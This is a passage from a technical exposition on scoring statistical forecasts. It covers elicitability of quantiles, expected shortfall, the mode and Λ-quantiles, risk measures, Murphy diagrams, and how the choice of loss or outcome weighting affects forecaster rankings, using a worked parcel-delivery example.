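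Expected shortfall matters more in practice, because banks use it to measure risk. At level α, it is the average outcome over the worst 1 − α of the probability. In the running example the worst outcomes are the longest deliveries, and the 20-day delivery has probability 0.2, so the expected shortfall at level 0.8 is 20 days. At level 0.75, the worst quarter also includes 0.05 of probability from the 6-day delivery, so the expected shortfall is (0.2 × 20 + 0.05 × 6)/0.25 = 17.2 days.

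The table shows how expected shortfall over the worst half fails the test.

| Delivery time | What the worst half contains | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 days | 3 days (0.5) | 3 |
| 0 days (0.75) or 6 days (0.25) | 6 days (0.25), 0 days (0.25) | 3 |
| Even mixture: 0 (0.375), 3 (0.5), 6 (0.125) | 6 days (0.125), 3 days (0.375) | 3.75 |

The worst half of the second row includes same-day deliveries. In the mixture, 3-day deliveries replace them, which raises the average. Gneiting constructs similar pairs for every level and shows that the problem also occurs for distributions with densities. He suggests that this may partly explain why researchers had written so much less about evaluating expected shortfall forecasts than quantile forecasts.

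### Expected shortfall and the lowest pinball loss

Variance and expected shortfall fail for the same reason, which a short calculation with pinball loss brings out. Write (y − x)⁺ for the amount by which the outcome exceeds the report, or zero if it doesn't. The pinball loss is then

(y − x)⁺ + (1 − α)(x − y).

If the outcome is above the report, this equals (y − x) − (1 − α)(y − x) = α(y − x), and if it is below, only the second term remains. With m for the mean, the expected loss is

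E(Y − x)⁺ + (1 − α)(x − m).

Now let the report be the α-quantile, q. The worst 1 − α of the probability lies at or above q, and its average is the expected shortfall, ES. It therefore exceeds q by ES − q on average, while the rest of the distribution doesn't exceed q at all. This gives E(Y − q)⁺ = (1 − α)(ES − q). When we substitute this into the expected loss, q cancels:

lowest expected pinball loss = (1 − α)(ES − m).

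In the delivery example at α = 0.8, this is 0.2 × (20 − 7) = 2.6, the value we found earlier for every report from 6 to 20 days. At α = 0.75 it is 0.25 × (17.2 − 7) = 2.55.

Expected shortfall is therefore the mean plus a multiple of the lowest expected pinball loss, and the variance is the lowest expected squared error. When two distributions are mixed, the same report is scored against both, so the lowest expected loss is at least the weighted average of the lowest expected losses for each distribution alone. It equals that average only if some report is best for both. No report is best for both the couriers who take 0 days and those who take 10, so mixing them raises the lowest expected squared error from 0 to 25.

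### When passing the test is enough

A statistic that passes the test is elicitable if it also meets some further conditions. The main one is continuity, meaning that a small change in the distribution changes the statistic only slightly. The statistic also must not be constant among all distributions close to a given one. Fissler and Ziegel credit this result to Ingo Steinwart and co-authors, who proved it in 2014. Nicolas Lambert proved closely related results.

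Under these conditions, the statistic has an identification function (with a slightly weaker definition than the one we used for quantiles). The function's expected value is positive for reports on one side of the statistic and negative for reports on the other. We can multiply the identification function by any positive function of the report and add up the resulting slopes to get a loss, as we did for quantiles.

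#### The mode

The mode is the best-known statistic that passes the test but is not elicitable. It passes because if two densities are both highest at 4 days, so is any weighted average of them.

If the outcomes are whole days, we can score the mode with a loss of 0 for an exactly correct report and 1 for any other. The expected loss is the probability of being wrong, which is lowest for the most likely day. This doesn't work for an outcome with a density, because any exact number has probability zero and every report has an expected loss of 1. Setting the loss to 0 for errors of up to some tolerance c doesn't generally score the mode either, because the best report is then the midpoint of the modal interval (the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability), and this midpoint need not be the mode.

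Gneiting noted that the midpoint approaches the mode as c shrinks, but wrote that he did not know whether any loss rewards the mode itself. In 2014, Heinrich proved that for several broad classes of distributions with a single mode, no loss does.

A rough argument shows why continuity matters. Suppose a density is highest at 4 days and, under some loss function, a report of 4 has a lower expected loss than a report of 10. Now move a tiny probability into a spike at 10 days, narrow enough to rise above the peak at 4. The mode jumps to 10, but the expected losses hardly change, so 4 is still the better report if the spike contains little enough probability. This assumes that the difference between the two losses stays bounded for outcomes near 10. The argument doesn't work for whole days, because a day with a tiny probability can't be the most likely one.

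Heinrich also tested the tolerance method on samples from a density with two peaks of different heights. He ran 1,000 trials for each of six tolerances from 0.5 down to 0.001. At every tolerance, the estimated midpoint was closer to the taller peak than to the lower one in at most 438 trials. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, conclude that the midpoint can be hard to estimate even though it is elicitable. For small tolerances the true midpoint lies very close to the taller peak, so the estimates were missing the midpoint as well as the mode.

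### The lowest of several quantiles

In the delivery example, every number from 6 to 20 days is a 0.8-quantile. Taggart and Loveday define the quantile as the lowest of these, 6 days. Wang and Ziegel (2014) observe in *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* that this statistic passes the level set test but isn't elicitable.

No loss is strictly consistent for the lowest 0.8-quantile, and an example with two outcomes is enough to show this. Suppose a parcel takes 6 days with probability p and 20 days otherwise. The lowest 0.8-quantile is 20 days when p is below 0.8 and 6 days when p is 0.8 or more. A strictly consistent loss would have to give 20 a lower expected loss than 6 in the first case and a higher one in the second. But the difference between the two expected losses is a linear function of p, so it can only change sign by passing through zero. The two reports therefore have to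 tie at p = 0.8, where 6 should be strictly better.

A loss can therefore reward a forecaster for reporting some 0.8-quantile, but not for picking the lowest one. Anyone who needs the lowest has to request it separately. Wang and Ziegel don't expect this to cause trouble in practice, because an outcome with a positive density has only one quantile at each level. Multiple quantiles at the same level are more of a concern for outcomes measured in counts or whole days.

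### Asking for two numbers

A forecaster who can't be rewarded for reporting the variance alone can be rewarded for reporting it together with the mean. The variance equals E(Y²) − m², and both E(Y²) and m are means, so each has a loss. For a pair of reports x₁ and x₂, we can use

(x₁ − y)² + (x₂ − y²)².

In the delivery example, the best reports are 7 and 93, so the variance is 93 − 7² = 44. The forecaster can instead report the mean and variance, 7 and 44, if the evaluator converts them to 7 and 44 + 7² before applying the loss. Fissler and Ziegel replace the squared errors with other Bregman losses so that the expected loss is finite whenever the variance is finite.

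The mean and variance together also pass the level set test, because any mixture of two distributions with the same mean and variance has that mean and variance too. The couriers who take 0 and 10 days are no longer a counterexample, because their means differ.

#### How many numbers are needed

Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, suggest asking how many numbers a forecaster must report before we can compute a given statistic. They show that the variance needs two. A statistic can fail the level set test and still need only one. The square of the mean fails because an outcome certain to be −1 and an outcome certain to be 1 both give 1, while an even mixture of the two gives 0. But we can still compute it by asking for the mean and squaring it.

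Counting how many numbers a forecaster must report makes sense only with some restriction on what those numbers can be. Without one, the digits of a single real number could in principle encode an entire distribution, so one number would be enough for any statistic. Frongillo and Kash therefore mostly require that the reported statistics have an identification function.

An evaluator can score the variance with a single report if they can observe two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, from the same distribution. The expected value of (y₁ − y₂)²/2 is the variance, so the evaluator can score the report by its squared error against that quantity. This might work for two parcels sent by the same courier under the same conditions, but not for next quarter's inflation, which we observe only once.

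Dearborn and Frongillo prove that no finite number of reported statistics is enough to determine the mode, provided the statistics have identification functions. Each such statistic places one linear condition on the distribution. Suppose a forecaster reports k of them, and the density consists of at least k + 2 separate bumps of almost equal height. One can then raise some bumps and lower others until a different bump is the tallest, without changing any of the k reports. The same reports are therefore compatible with different modes. A second proof covers mixtures of normal distributions, so the result doesn't depend on artificial shapes.

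#### Expected shortfall together with its quantile

Expected shortfall was a harder case than the variance, because it isn't a simple function of a few means. In 2015, Fissler and Ziegel proved that it is elicitable together with the quantile at the same level, if the outcome has a finite mean and the quantile is unique. Their result disproved a conjecture by Frongillo and Kash that non-elicitable statistics could be scored jointly only by converting the reports into elicitable ones, as with the variance.

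The calculation with pinball loss suggests how to build a suitable loss. For a reported quantile q, define

z = q + (y − q)⁺/(1 − α).

The expected value of z is the mean plus 1/(1 − α) times the expected pinball loss of q. It is therefore lowest when q is the true quantile, where it equals the expected shortfall.

Scoring a reported shortfall e by its squared error against z would not work. A forecaster in the delivery example could report 20 for both q and e. Then z would be 20 for every outcome and the loss would always be zero. We need a loss that also rewards a low expected z. For positive outcomes, one such loss is

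L(q, e, y) = ln e + z/e.

This loss belongs to Fissler and Ziegel's family once we change the signs, since they treat low outcomes as the bad ones. For any e, the expected loss is lowest when the expected z is lowest, which happens when q is the true quantile. The expected z is then ES, so the expected loss is ln e + ES/e. Its slope in e is (e − ES)/e², which changes from negative to positive at e = ES, so the expected loss is lowest there.

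The table gives expected losses in the delivery example at α = 0.75, where the quantile is 6 days and the expected shortfall is 17.2 days.

| Reported quantile | Reported shortfall | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.2 | 3.845 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 3.915 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.918 |
| 6 | 25 | 3.907 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.996 |

Fissler and Ziegel show that, under further conditions, no strictly consistent loss for the quantile and expected shortfall together splits into one loss for the quantile and another for the shortfall. An evaluator who wants to compare two forecasters' expected shortfalls therefore has to judge their quantiles at the same time, and the forecaster with the better shortfall may lose because of a worse quantile.

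The approach extends to weighted averages of expected shortfalls at several levels. For k levels between 0 and 1, reporting the k quantiles and the weighted average is enough.

### Several quantiles at once

By contrast, we can score several quantiles together by adding up a loss for each. Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under certain conditions, every strictly consistent loss for the whole set is such a sum, so the loss for a reported 0.25-quantile can't depend on what the forecaster reports for the 0.75-quantile.

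The reason appears when we extend Osband's principle to two reports, x₁ and x₂, for quantiles at levels α₁ and α₂. The slopes of the expected loss in the two directions must have the form

- in x₁: h₁₁ (F(x₁) − α₁) + h₁₂ (F(x₂) − α₂)
- in x₂: h₂₁ (F(x₁) − α₁) + h₂₂ (F(x₂) − α₂)

where each h may depend on both reports but not on F. Differentiating the first slope with respect to x₂ must give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to x₁. At the true quantiles, the terms in brackets are zero and only the density f remains, so

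h₁₂ f(x₂) = h₂₁ f(x₁).

This has to hold for every distribution with these two quantiles. Two such distributions can have the same density at x₂ but different densities at x₁, so h₁₂ and h₂₁ must both be zero. A similar argument shows that h₁₁ depends only on x₁ and h₂₂ only on x₂, so the loss is a sum of one term for each quantile.

The proof requires a class of distributions that contains the mixtures of its members and is varied enough for the densities at the quantiles to change independently. The expected loss must also be smooth. The argument fails for means, because the densities drop out and h₁₂ = h₂₁ is enough. For example, the loss for the mean and second moment above remains strictly consistent when we add the product (x₁ − y)(x₂ − y²).

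An evaluator who wants the interquartile range can therefore ask for both quartiles (3 and 6 days in the delivery example) and subtract the lower from the upper. But no loss for the two quartiles can include a separate reward for getting the range right.

#### Prediction intervals

The same ideas show which prediction intervals we can score. An interval between two named quantiles can be scored because it is a pair of quantiles. Forecasters are often asked for something vaguer, any interval that contains the outcome with probability 1/2. Brehmer and Gneiting use the sharper level set test to show that such an interval isn't elicitable.

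Suppose the interval from 2 to 5 days has probability 0.5 under each of two continuous distributions, while the interval from 4 to 8 days has probability 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other. Under an even mixture, both intervals have probability 0.5. The interval from 4 to 8 days is then a correct answer for the mixture but not for either distribution, so the mixture has more correct answers than the two distributions have in common.

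Brehmer and Gneiting show that the *shortest* interval with probability 1/2 isn't elicitable for the distributions that matter in practice. If we instead fix the length and ask for the interval of that length with the most probability, we get the modal interval, which is elicitable.

### Risk measures

A risk measure summarizes the possible losses on an investment in one number, which a bank or regulator can use to decide how much capital to hold. The most common one, Value at Risk, is a quantile of the losses, and the main alternative is expected shortfall.

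Both belong to a large family called distortion risk measures. These are roughly weighted averages of quantiles, with weights that depend only on the level. Value at Risk puts all the weight on one level, expected shortfall spreads it evenly over the levels above α, and the mean spreads it evenly over all levels. Wang and Ziegel prove that quantiles and the mean are essentially the only elicitable members of the family. Kou and Peng had reached the same conclusion with a longer proof.

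The proof needs only the level set test and distributions with up to three outcomes. If an investment loses x with probability 1 − λ and a larger amount y with probability λ, any distortion risk measure has the value

x + h(λ)(y − x),

where h(λ) is the weight on the larger loss. For the mean, h(λ) = λ. Choose x and y so that the value is 1, and mix this investment with a certain loss of 1, giving the investment a share p of the mixture. The test requires the value to remain 1 for every p, which leads to the equation

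h(λ) (1 − h(1 − p(1 − λ))) = (1 − h(λ)) h(pλ).

Wang and Ziegel show that only two kinds of h satisfy this equation for all λ and p: h(λ) = λ, which gives the mean, and an h that jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, which gives a quantile. The earlier table with 0, 3 and 6 days shows the equation failing. For expected shortfall over the worst half, h(λ) is 2λ up to λ = 1/2 and 1 after that, so with λ = 0.25 and p = 0.5, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.125.

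#### Coherent risk measures

A well-known defect of Value at Risk is that combining two investments can raise it above the sum of their separate values. Suppose two independent loans each lose €100 with probability 0.04 and nothing otherwise. The 0.95-quantile of the loss is zero for each loan. At least one of them loses money with probability 1 − 0.96² ≈ 0.078, so the 0.95-quantile for the two together is €100. A bank could therefore make its risk appear to be zero by assessing each loan separately.

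This cannot happen with a coherent risk measure, because its value for a combination never exceeds the sum of the separate values. A coherent measure must also meet some simpler requirements, such as that doubling an investment doubles its risk. Expected shortfall meets all of these requirements but is not elicitable, whereas quantiles are elicitable but not coherent.

Expectiles are both coherent and elicitable if their level is at least 1/2 and large outcomes are the bad ones. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) presents them as one way out of the dilemma, alongside reporting expected shortfall with its quantile. They are also the only statistics with both properties. Wang and Ziegel credit this result to Bellini and Bignozzi, who used a slightly stricter definition of elicitability. The result doesn't extend to *convex* risk measures, a wider class in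 which the risk of a weighted average of two investments can't exceed the weighted average of their risks. The entropic risk measure, ln E(exp Y), is convex, and it is elicitable because it is a one-to-one function of a mean, but it isn't an expectile.

Elicitability alone doesn't settle which risk measure a bank should use. An expectile is harder to explain than a quantile or an average of the worst losses. Wang and Ziegel conclude that no risk measure is suitable in every situation. Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, but it can be scored jointly with a quantile, which weakens that objection to using it.

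### Quantiles whose level varies

A quantile has one fixed level α, but someone may want the level to depend on the size of the report. For example, a shop may want to be 90% sure of meeting a promise shorter than 10 days, but accept 60% for longer promises because customers dislike them so much. Λ-quantiles (lambda-quantiles) allow this by replacing α with a function Λ(x). The Λ-quantile is the lowest x at which F(x) reaches Λ(x).

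In the delivery example, F is 0.8 between 6 and 20 days. This is below the 0.9 the shop requires for promises under 10 days, but above the 0.6 it requires from 10 days on. The Λ-quantile is therefore 10 days. The lowest ordinary quantile is 4 days at level 0.6 and 20 days at level 0.9.

Bellini and Liebrich (2026), in *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope*, study which of these statistics we can score. They use a loss that generalizes pinball loss by letting the cost per day vary:

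- if the report is too low, the loss is the integral of Λ(t) from x to y
- if the report is too high, the loss is the integral of 1 − Λ(t) from y to x

For a constant Λ this is ordinary pinball loss. With the shop's Λ, promising 6 days for a parcel that takes 20 gives a loss of 4 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6 = 9.6. The loss is still piecewise linear, but it can have an extra corner at 10 days, where the loss per day changes.

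The slope of the expected loss is now F(x) − Λ(x) instead of F(x) − α. For the shop, the slope is −0.1 between 6 and 10 days and 0.2 between 10 and 20, so the best report is 10 days. Bellini and Liebrich prove that this loss is strictly consistent among distributions with a finite mean whose F crosses Λ exactly once, from below to above. Within that class, Λ can have almost any shape.

For distributions in general, the level set test limits the choice of Λ. Bellini and Liebrich show that a Λ-quantile passes the test if Λ never drops suddenly just to the right of a point. Unless Λ oscillates infinitely often, the Λ-quantile fails only if Λ drops immediately after some point and then starts to climb. In that case, no loss can work for all distributions.

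Even if a statistic passes the test, the Λ-quantile may not minimize the expected generalized pinball loss. Suppose the shop accepts 50% for promises under 5 days but requires 90% for promises of 5 days or more. In the delivery example, the Λ-quantile is 4 days, where F first reaches Λ. But Λ jumps above F at 5 days and stays above it until 20. Over that stretch the expected loss falls by more than it rose between 4 and 5 days, so it is lowest at 20 days, 1.6 below its value at 4. This can't happen if Λ never increases, because F(x) − Λ(x) can't become negative again once it is positive.

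## Choosing among losses for the same quantile: scaling, weighting and transformation

The true quantile is the best report under a GPL loss, whatever the function g. The choice of g matters when an evaluator compares forecasts that are all somewhat wrong.

Suppose two forecasters each predict two deliveries, which turn out to take 1 day and 100 days.

| Reports | Average absolute error | Average absolute error of logarithms |
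|---|---|---|
| 2 and 100 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 and 90 | 5 | 0.05 |

Both losses reward reporting the median, but they rank the forecasters in opposite orders. On the plain scale, an error of 10 days is ten times as bad as an error of 1 day. On the log scale, the loss depends only on the ratio of the report to the outcome, so reporting 2 days when the outcome is 1 is much worse than reporting 90 when it is 100. A shop that pays for storage by the day should prefer the first forecaster, while someone who wants to know which method is usually closer in percentage terms should prefer the second.

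Taking logarithms is safe here only because the target is a quantile. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) shows that if we take the squared error of the logarithms instead, the best report changes from the mean to the geometric mean, exp(E ln Y). In the delivery example, the mean is 7 days and the geometric mean is about 4.9.

The log scale has become popular for forecasting epidemics, where case numbers differ greatly between countries and weeks. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* applied it to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases and deaths from many models. The scores, which combine pinball losses at several quantile levels, became more even across countries, dates and targets, and the ranking of the models changed noticeably. On the plain scale, a model that missed a peak and overshot had a much higher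 loss than one that missed the start of a new wave, while on the log scale their losses were about the same.

When this week's case count in an epidemic is known, the difference between the logarithms of the report and the outcome also equals the error in the predicted growth rate multiplied by the time from this week to the outcome. An evaluator who cares about how fast the epidemic grows may therefore prefer the log scale even within a single country.

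### Units and sizes

A loss is homogeneous of order b if multiplying both the report and the outcome by a positive number c multiplies the loss by c^b. For positive outcomes, Gneiting recommends the GPL losses with this property as appealing choices. Apart from a positive factor, they come from

g(x) = x^b / b, or g(x) = ln x when b = 0.

Pinball loss has b = 1, and the log version has b = 0. Changing the units from days to hours therefore multiplies every pinball loss by 24 and leaves every log loss unchanged. Under each loss, the forecasters keep the same ranking after the change of units.

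Other choices of g don't guarantee this. Evaluators often replace ln x with ln(1 + x), because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Suppose the deliveries again take 1 and 100 days, and one forecaster reports 2 and 100 while another reports 1 and 60. With times in days, the total absolute errors on this scale are 0.41 and 0.50, so the first forecaster wins. With times in hours, they are 0.67 and 0.51, so the second wins. The ranking changes because the added 1 is a day in the first case and an hour in the second, so an evaluator who uses ln(1 + x) has to choose the unit.

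The order b also determines how much large quantities count in the average loss. If one region's deliveries take ten times as long as another's, and the forecasts are equally accurate in percentage terms, the slower region contributes ten times as much to the average pinball loss. At b = 1/2 it contributes about three times as much, and at b = 0 the two regions contribute equally.

For a quantity with an arbitrary zero, such as temperature in Celsius, ratios and log scales have no meaning. Pinball loss is the natural choice because it depends only on the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every loss by 1.8, and the 32-degree shift cancels in the difference.

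A percentage error is another common way to handle different sizes. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* points out that the absolute error of logarithms is close to the symmetric percentage error, which divides |x − y| by the average of x and y. The two stay fairly close even when report and outcome differ by a factor of 2 or 3. At a factor of 3, the log error is 1.10 and the symmetric percentage error is 1.00. The log error has the advantage that reporting the median always minimizes its expected value, which isn't guaranteed for the symmetric percentage error because it isn't a GPL loss.

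### Bets on a threshold

Breaking the loss into small decisions shows what a choice of g does. One such decision is whether to take the earlier bet, which risks €1 to win €3, now on a parcel taking more than θ days. The bet is worth taking when the 0.75-quantile of the delivery time is above θ, so a customer who has only a forecaster's report x bets whenever x exceeds θ.

Compare this customer with someone who knows the outcome in advance. The customer's regret is the money missed by not knowing:

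- €3 if x ≤ θ < y, because the customer turned down a winning bet
- €1 if y ≤ θ < x, because the customer took a losing one
- nothing otherwise

Dividing by 4 gives penalties of 0.75 and 0.25. In general, the penalties are α for a missed win and 1 − α for a losing bet. Ehm and colleagues call the loss with these penalties the elementary loss at θ. It is the GPL loss whose g jumps from 0 to 1 at θ, so it is consistent, but not strictly consistent, for the α-quantile.

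They prove that every GPL loss is a weighted sum of elementary losses, or an integral when the thresholds form a continuum:

L(x, y) = ∫ (elementary loss at θ) dg(θ).

For a smooth g, the weight at θ is the slope g′(θ). Pinball loss has g(x) = x, so it weights all thresholds equally. If the shop promises 6 days and the parcel takes 20, the elementary loss is 0.75 at every threshold from 6 up to 20. Integrating over these thresholds gives the pinball loss, 14 × 0.75 = 10.5.

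With g(x) = ln x, the weight at θ is 1/θ, so a bet at θ = 2 days counts ten times as much as a bet at θ = 20 days. This is why an error of a given number of days adds more to the log-scale loss when the delivery is quick. With g(x) = x², the weight is 2θ, so bets at long delivery times count most.

An evaluator can therefore choose g according to which thresholds matter to the forecast's users. If a shop refunds the postage on deliveries that take more than 10 days, thresholds near 10 should get more weight. If users face many different thresholds and nobody knows how those thresholds are distributed, equal weights are a reasonable default, though still a choice the evaluator makes.

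The weights can also reflect what an evaluator can observe. Taggart and colleagues consider products that are still working when a study ends, so their full lifetimes are unknown. For quantile forecasts, they count only the thresholds before the end of the study. For deliveries, suppose the evaluator stops watching after 10 days. With g(x) = min(x, 10) and α = 0.75, a promise of 6 days has a loss of 0.75 × 4 = 3 for any parcel that hasn't arrived by then, whether it arrives on day 11 or day 20. The expected loss is lowest at the true quantile if that quantile is below 10 days, but all reports above 10 get the same loss.

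### The Murphy diagram

An evaluator can look at every threshold separately instead of choosing the weights. A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary loss against θ. Ehm and colleagues named it after Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for probability forecasts in 1977.

In the delivery example, we can write the diagram as a table. If the report is at or below θ, the expected elementary loss is α(1 − F(θ)), and if it is above θ, the expected loss is (1 − α)F(θ). With α = 0.75, this gives:

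| Threshold θ (days) | F(θ) | Report 4 | Report 6 | Report 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up to 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 up to 4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 up to 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 up to 20 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The losses are zero at all other thresholds. The area under each curve is the expected pinball loss. For a report of 6, this area is 0.05 + 0.10 + 2 × 0.15 + 14 × 0.15 = 2.55.

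One forecast dominates another if it does at least as well under every GPL loss. On the diagram, the dominant forecast's curve is never above the other's. The report of 6 days is the true 0.75-quantile, so it dominates both of the others.

The curves for 4 and 20 days cross. The report of 20 is better by 0.15 for thresholds between 4 and 6 days, and the report of 4 is better by 0.05 between 6 and 20. The report of 4 has the lower pinball loss because the second range is seven times as wide. The log scale shrinks the second range relative to the first, and the two reports nearly tie. With g(x) = −1/x, which gives even more weight to short deliveries, 20 wins. So when two curves cross, the evaluator can make either forecast win by choosing a suitable g.

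For real forecasts, the curves are averages over many cases. Each curve for a quantile forecast is a step function that changes only at a report or an outcome, so the curves of two forecasters only need to be compared at no more than 3n thresholds to check whether one dominates the other over n cases.

Ehm and colleagues used the diagram to compare two methods for forecasting the 0.9-quantile of wind speed two hours ahead at an American wind farm, with data from 5,136 hours in 2003. One was a simple time-series model. The other was more elaborate, using measurements from other sites and allowing for different wind regimes, and it performed better in the diagram. A simpler check led to the same conclusion. Both methods' forecasts exceeded the outcome about 90% of the time, as forecasts of the 0.9-quantile should, but the elaborate method's forecasts were lower, averaging 9.2 metres per second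 against 9.7.

The same kind of diagram works for means, with an elementary loss of |y − θ| whenever θ lies between the report and the outcome. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) warns that noise in the outcomes contaminates such a diagram. At any threshold, only cases with the report and outcome on opposite sides contribute. There may be few of these in the tails, where a handful of unusual outcomes can make two curves cross. Ehm and colleagues therefore add confidence bands to the difference between the curves. The bands apply to each threshold separately, so a brief excursion outside them on a long curve is weak evidence of a real difference.

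### When the ranking depends on the loss

Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, gives three conditions under which the choice of g can't change the ranking of two forecasters:

- One of them has all the information that the other has, and some useful information besides.
- Both use models that are correct for the quantile, given their information.
- Neither model contains estimation error.

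This is because the better-informed forecaster could always copy the other's report. Under every GPL loss, reporting the true quantile given the extra information has an expected loss no higher than copying would. An evaluator can therefore identify the better-informed forecaster by comparing expected pinball losses, without checking other GPL losses.

If any of the three conditions fails, the ranking may reverse. Patton shows this with simulated daily share returns whose mean and volatility change from day to day. One forecaster knows the current mean but assumes constant volatility, and the other knows the current volatility but assumes a constant mean, so neither has all the other's information. Patton scored both over 10,000 days with homogeneous GPL losses of different orders b, extended to allow negative returns.

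For the 0.05-quantile, the forecaster who knew the volatility scored better at every order b. We would expect this, because a change in volatility moves the tails of a distribution more than its centre. For the 0.25-quantile, the forecaster who knew the mean scored better when b was below about 1, and the one who knew the volatility scored better when b was above it. The ranking therefore changed almost exactly at pinball loss, the most common loss for quantiles, which has b = 1. A higher order gives more weight to thresholds far from zero, which matter mostly on volatile days. This probably explains why knowing the volatility became more useful as b increased.

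In a later version of the paper, Patton compared year-ahead forecasts of American inflation from a survey of professional forecasters and the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, using 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016. Patton treated the answers as forecasts of the mean and scored them with two families of Bregman losses. The first uses φ(x) = |x|^k, which gives squared error at k = 2. The professionals did better for k below about 3.5, and the consumers above it. The second uses an exponential φ with a parameter a, and approaches squared error as a approaches 0. The ranking in this family switched at about a = 0.5.

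Ehm and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a slightly shorter series. On their Murphy diagram, the professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, perhaps because the consumers' answers were closer to the high inflation rates before 1992. Large values of k and a give more weight to high thresholds, so the two analyses agree. But the confidence bands included zero at every threshold, so the data are compatible with no real difference between the surveys, and the reversal may be partly due to chance.

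The ranking of individual professional forecasters sometimes depended on the loss. When Patton compared forecasters 20 and 506 (the survey identifies them only by number), the ranking switched at k = 2.25 in the first family and at a = 0 in the second, both very close to squared error. But forecaster 510 beat forecaster 506 under every loss in both families.

How often one forecast dominates another in practice is less clear. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls dominance rare and suggests choosing a loss by further criteria such as homogeneity. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, show that for forecasts of the mean, dominance can occur even when neither forecaster has all the other's information, or when the models contain errors. Patton's conditions are sufficient for a stable ranking but not necessary. In one example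 from Ehm and colleagues, professional forecasters predicted recessions better than a statistical model at every threshold over 186 quarters, although neither obviously met the ideal conditions.

### Announcing the loss or naming the statistic

Patton concludes that an evaluator should announce the exact loss in advance. Gneiting had argued that naming the statistic could be enough, as long as the evaluator then used a loss consistent with it.

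For a forecaster with a full predictive distribution, Gneiting's advice is sufficient, because announcing g would not change the best report. Patton's advice matters to forecasters who have to simplify. In one of his examples, the outcome is X² plus noise, where X is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, but the forecaster uses a straight line in X. Under squared error, the best line has intercept 0 and slope 2. Under a Bregman loss that gives more weight to high forecasts, it has intercept −3 and slope 4. Both lines are meant to predict the mean, but neither can match it everywhere, so the loss determines where the line should fit best.

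Ehm and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that forecasters whose pay or prize depends on a loss should know it in advance, and they cite the competition website Kaggle as an example of good practice. But a national weather service has many users with different costs, some of them confidential, so no single loss represents all its users. In such cases, Ehm and colleagues recommend naming the statistic and publishing a Murphy diagram.

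This seems the most practical arrangement, but it doesn't help an organizer who has to pick one winner. If the curves cross, the winner depends on the weights, so the organizer should choose them before seeing the forecasts. Reporting several losses is harmless if they are all consistent for the requested quantile. Averaging their rankings is riskier because, as Patton notes, it can hide a forecaster who is clearly best under the loss that matters to a particular user.

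### Weighting by the outcome

Unlike the threshold-dependent weights discussed so far, weights that depend on the outcome change which statistic minimizes the expected loss.

Multiplying a loss L(x, y) by a weight w(y) changes the expected loss in the same way, apart from a constant factor, as keeping the original loss, multiplying each outcome's probability by w(y) and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The best report is therefore the original statistic of the reweighted distribution, as Gneiting proves in general.

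Absolute percentage error is absolute error with weight 1/y, which explains why its best report in the delivery example is only 3 days.

| Report (days) | Expected absolute percentage error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 1.08 |

Under absolute percentage error, even a report of 2 days, the fastest possible delivery, scores better than the true median of 4. A report that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high has no such limit. A business that judges its planners by this measure therefore encourages them to forecast too little demand. Gneiting advises businesses to reconsider whether they want this incentive.

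Dividing by the report instead has the opposite effect. We can write the relative error as

|x − y|/x = y × |1/x − 1/y|.

The first factor is a weight equal to the outcome, and the second is a GPL loss for the median with g(x) = −1/x, apart from a factor of 2. In the delivery example, the weights are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20, which add up to 35. The last outcome has more than half of the total weight, so the best report is 20 days. Two measures that both look like a "percentage error" therefore have best reports of 3 and 20 days.

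Similarly, the expected squared percentage error, (x − y)²/y², is smallest when x is the mean of the distribution reweighted by 1/y². In the example, that mean is about 2.9 days, while the unweighted mean is 7.

An evaluator can introduce such weights without noticing, by selecting which cases to score. Suppose a shop is most worried about slow deliveries and evaluates median forecasts only on parcels that took more than 5 days. This gives a weight of 1 to the outcomes 6 and 20 and 0 to the others. Every report from 6 to 20 days is then a best report, so a forecaster who honestly reported 4 would score worse than one who always predicted a delay. A safer way to emphasize slow deliveries is to score every parcel and put more weight on high thresholds. With g(x) = max(x, 5), for example, only thresholds above 5 days count, and 4 is still among the best reports.

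#### Dividing by a fixed scale

Dividing the absolute error by a positive number fixed before the outcome is known doesn't change which report is best. If past deliveries on a route averaged 7 days, the evaluator can divide each absolute error on that route by 7. This divides the expected loss of every report by 7, so the median is still the best report.

The scale does affect comparisons over several routes. If another route has averaged 70 days, dividing by the past average makes a 10-day error there count as much as a 1-day error on the first route. If one forecaster is better on the short route and another on the long one, the scale can affect which of them scores better overall. But neither can improve their average score by reporting something other than the median.

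The scale must not depend on the outcome, even indirectly. If the evaluator divides the loss by the average of this month's deliveries, each outcome affects its own divisor. The effect is negligible with thousands of parcels, but with three or four the scaled loss resembles a percentage error.

### Rainfall scores that depend on the climate

Meteorologists also adapt losses to local conditions by making them equitable, which means that every constant forecast has the same expected loss when the outcome follows the local climate. Always predicting a dry day then has the same expected loss as always predicting 10 mm of rain. The best-known equitable loss for rainfall is SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), which researchers now use to evaluate both traditional and machine-learning weather models.

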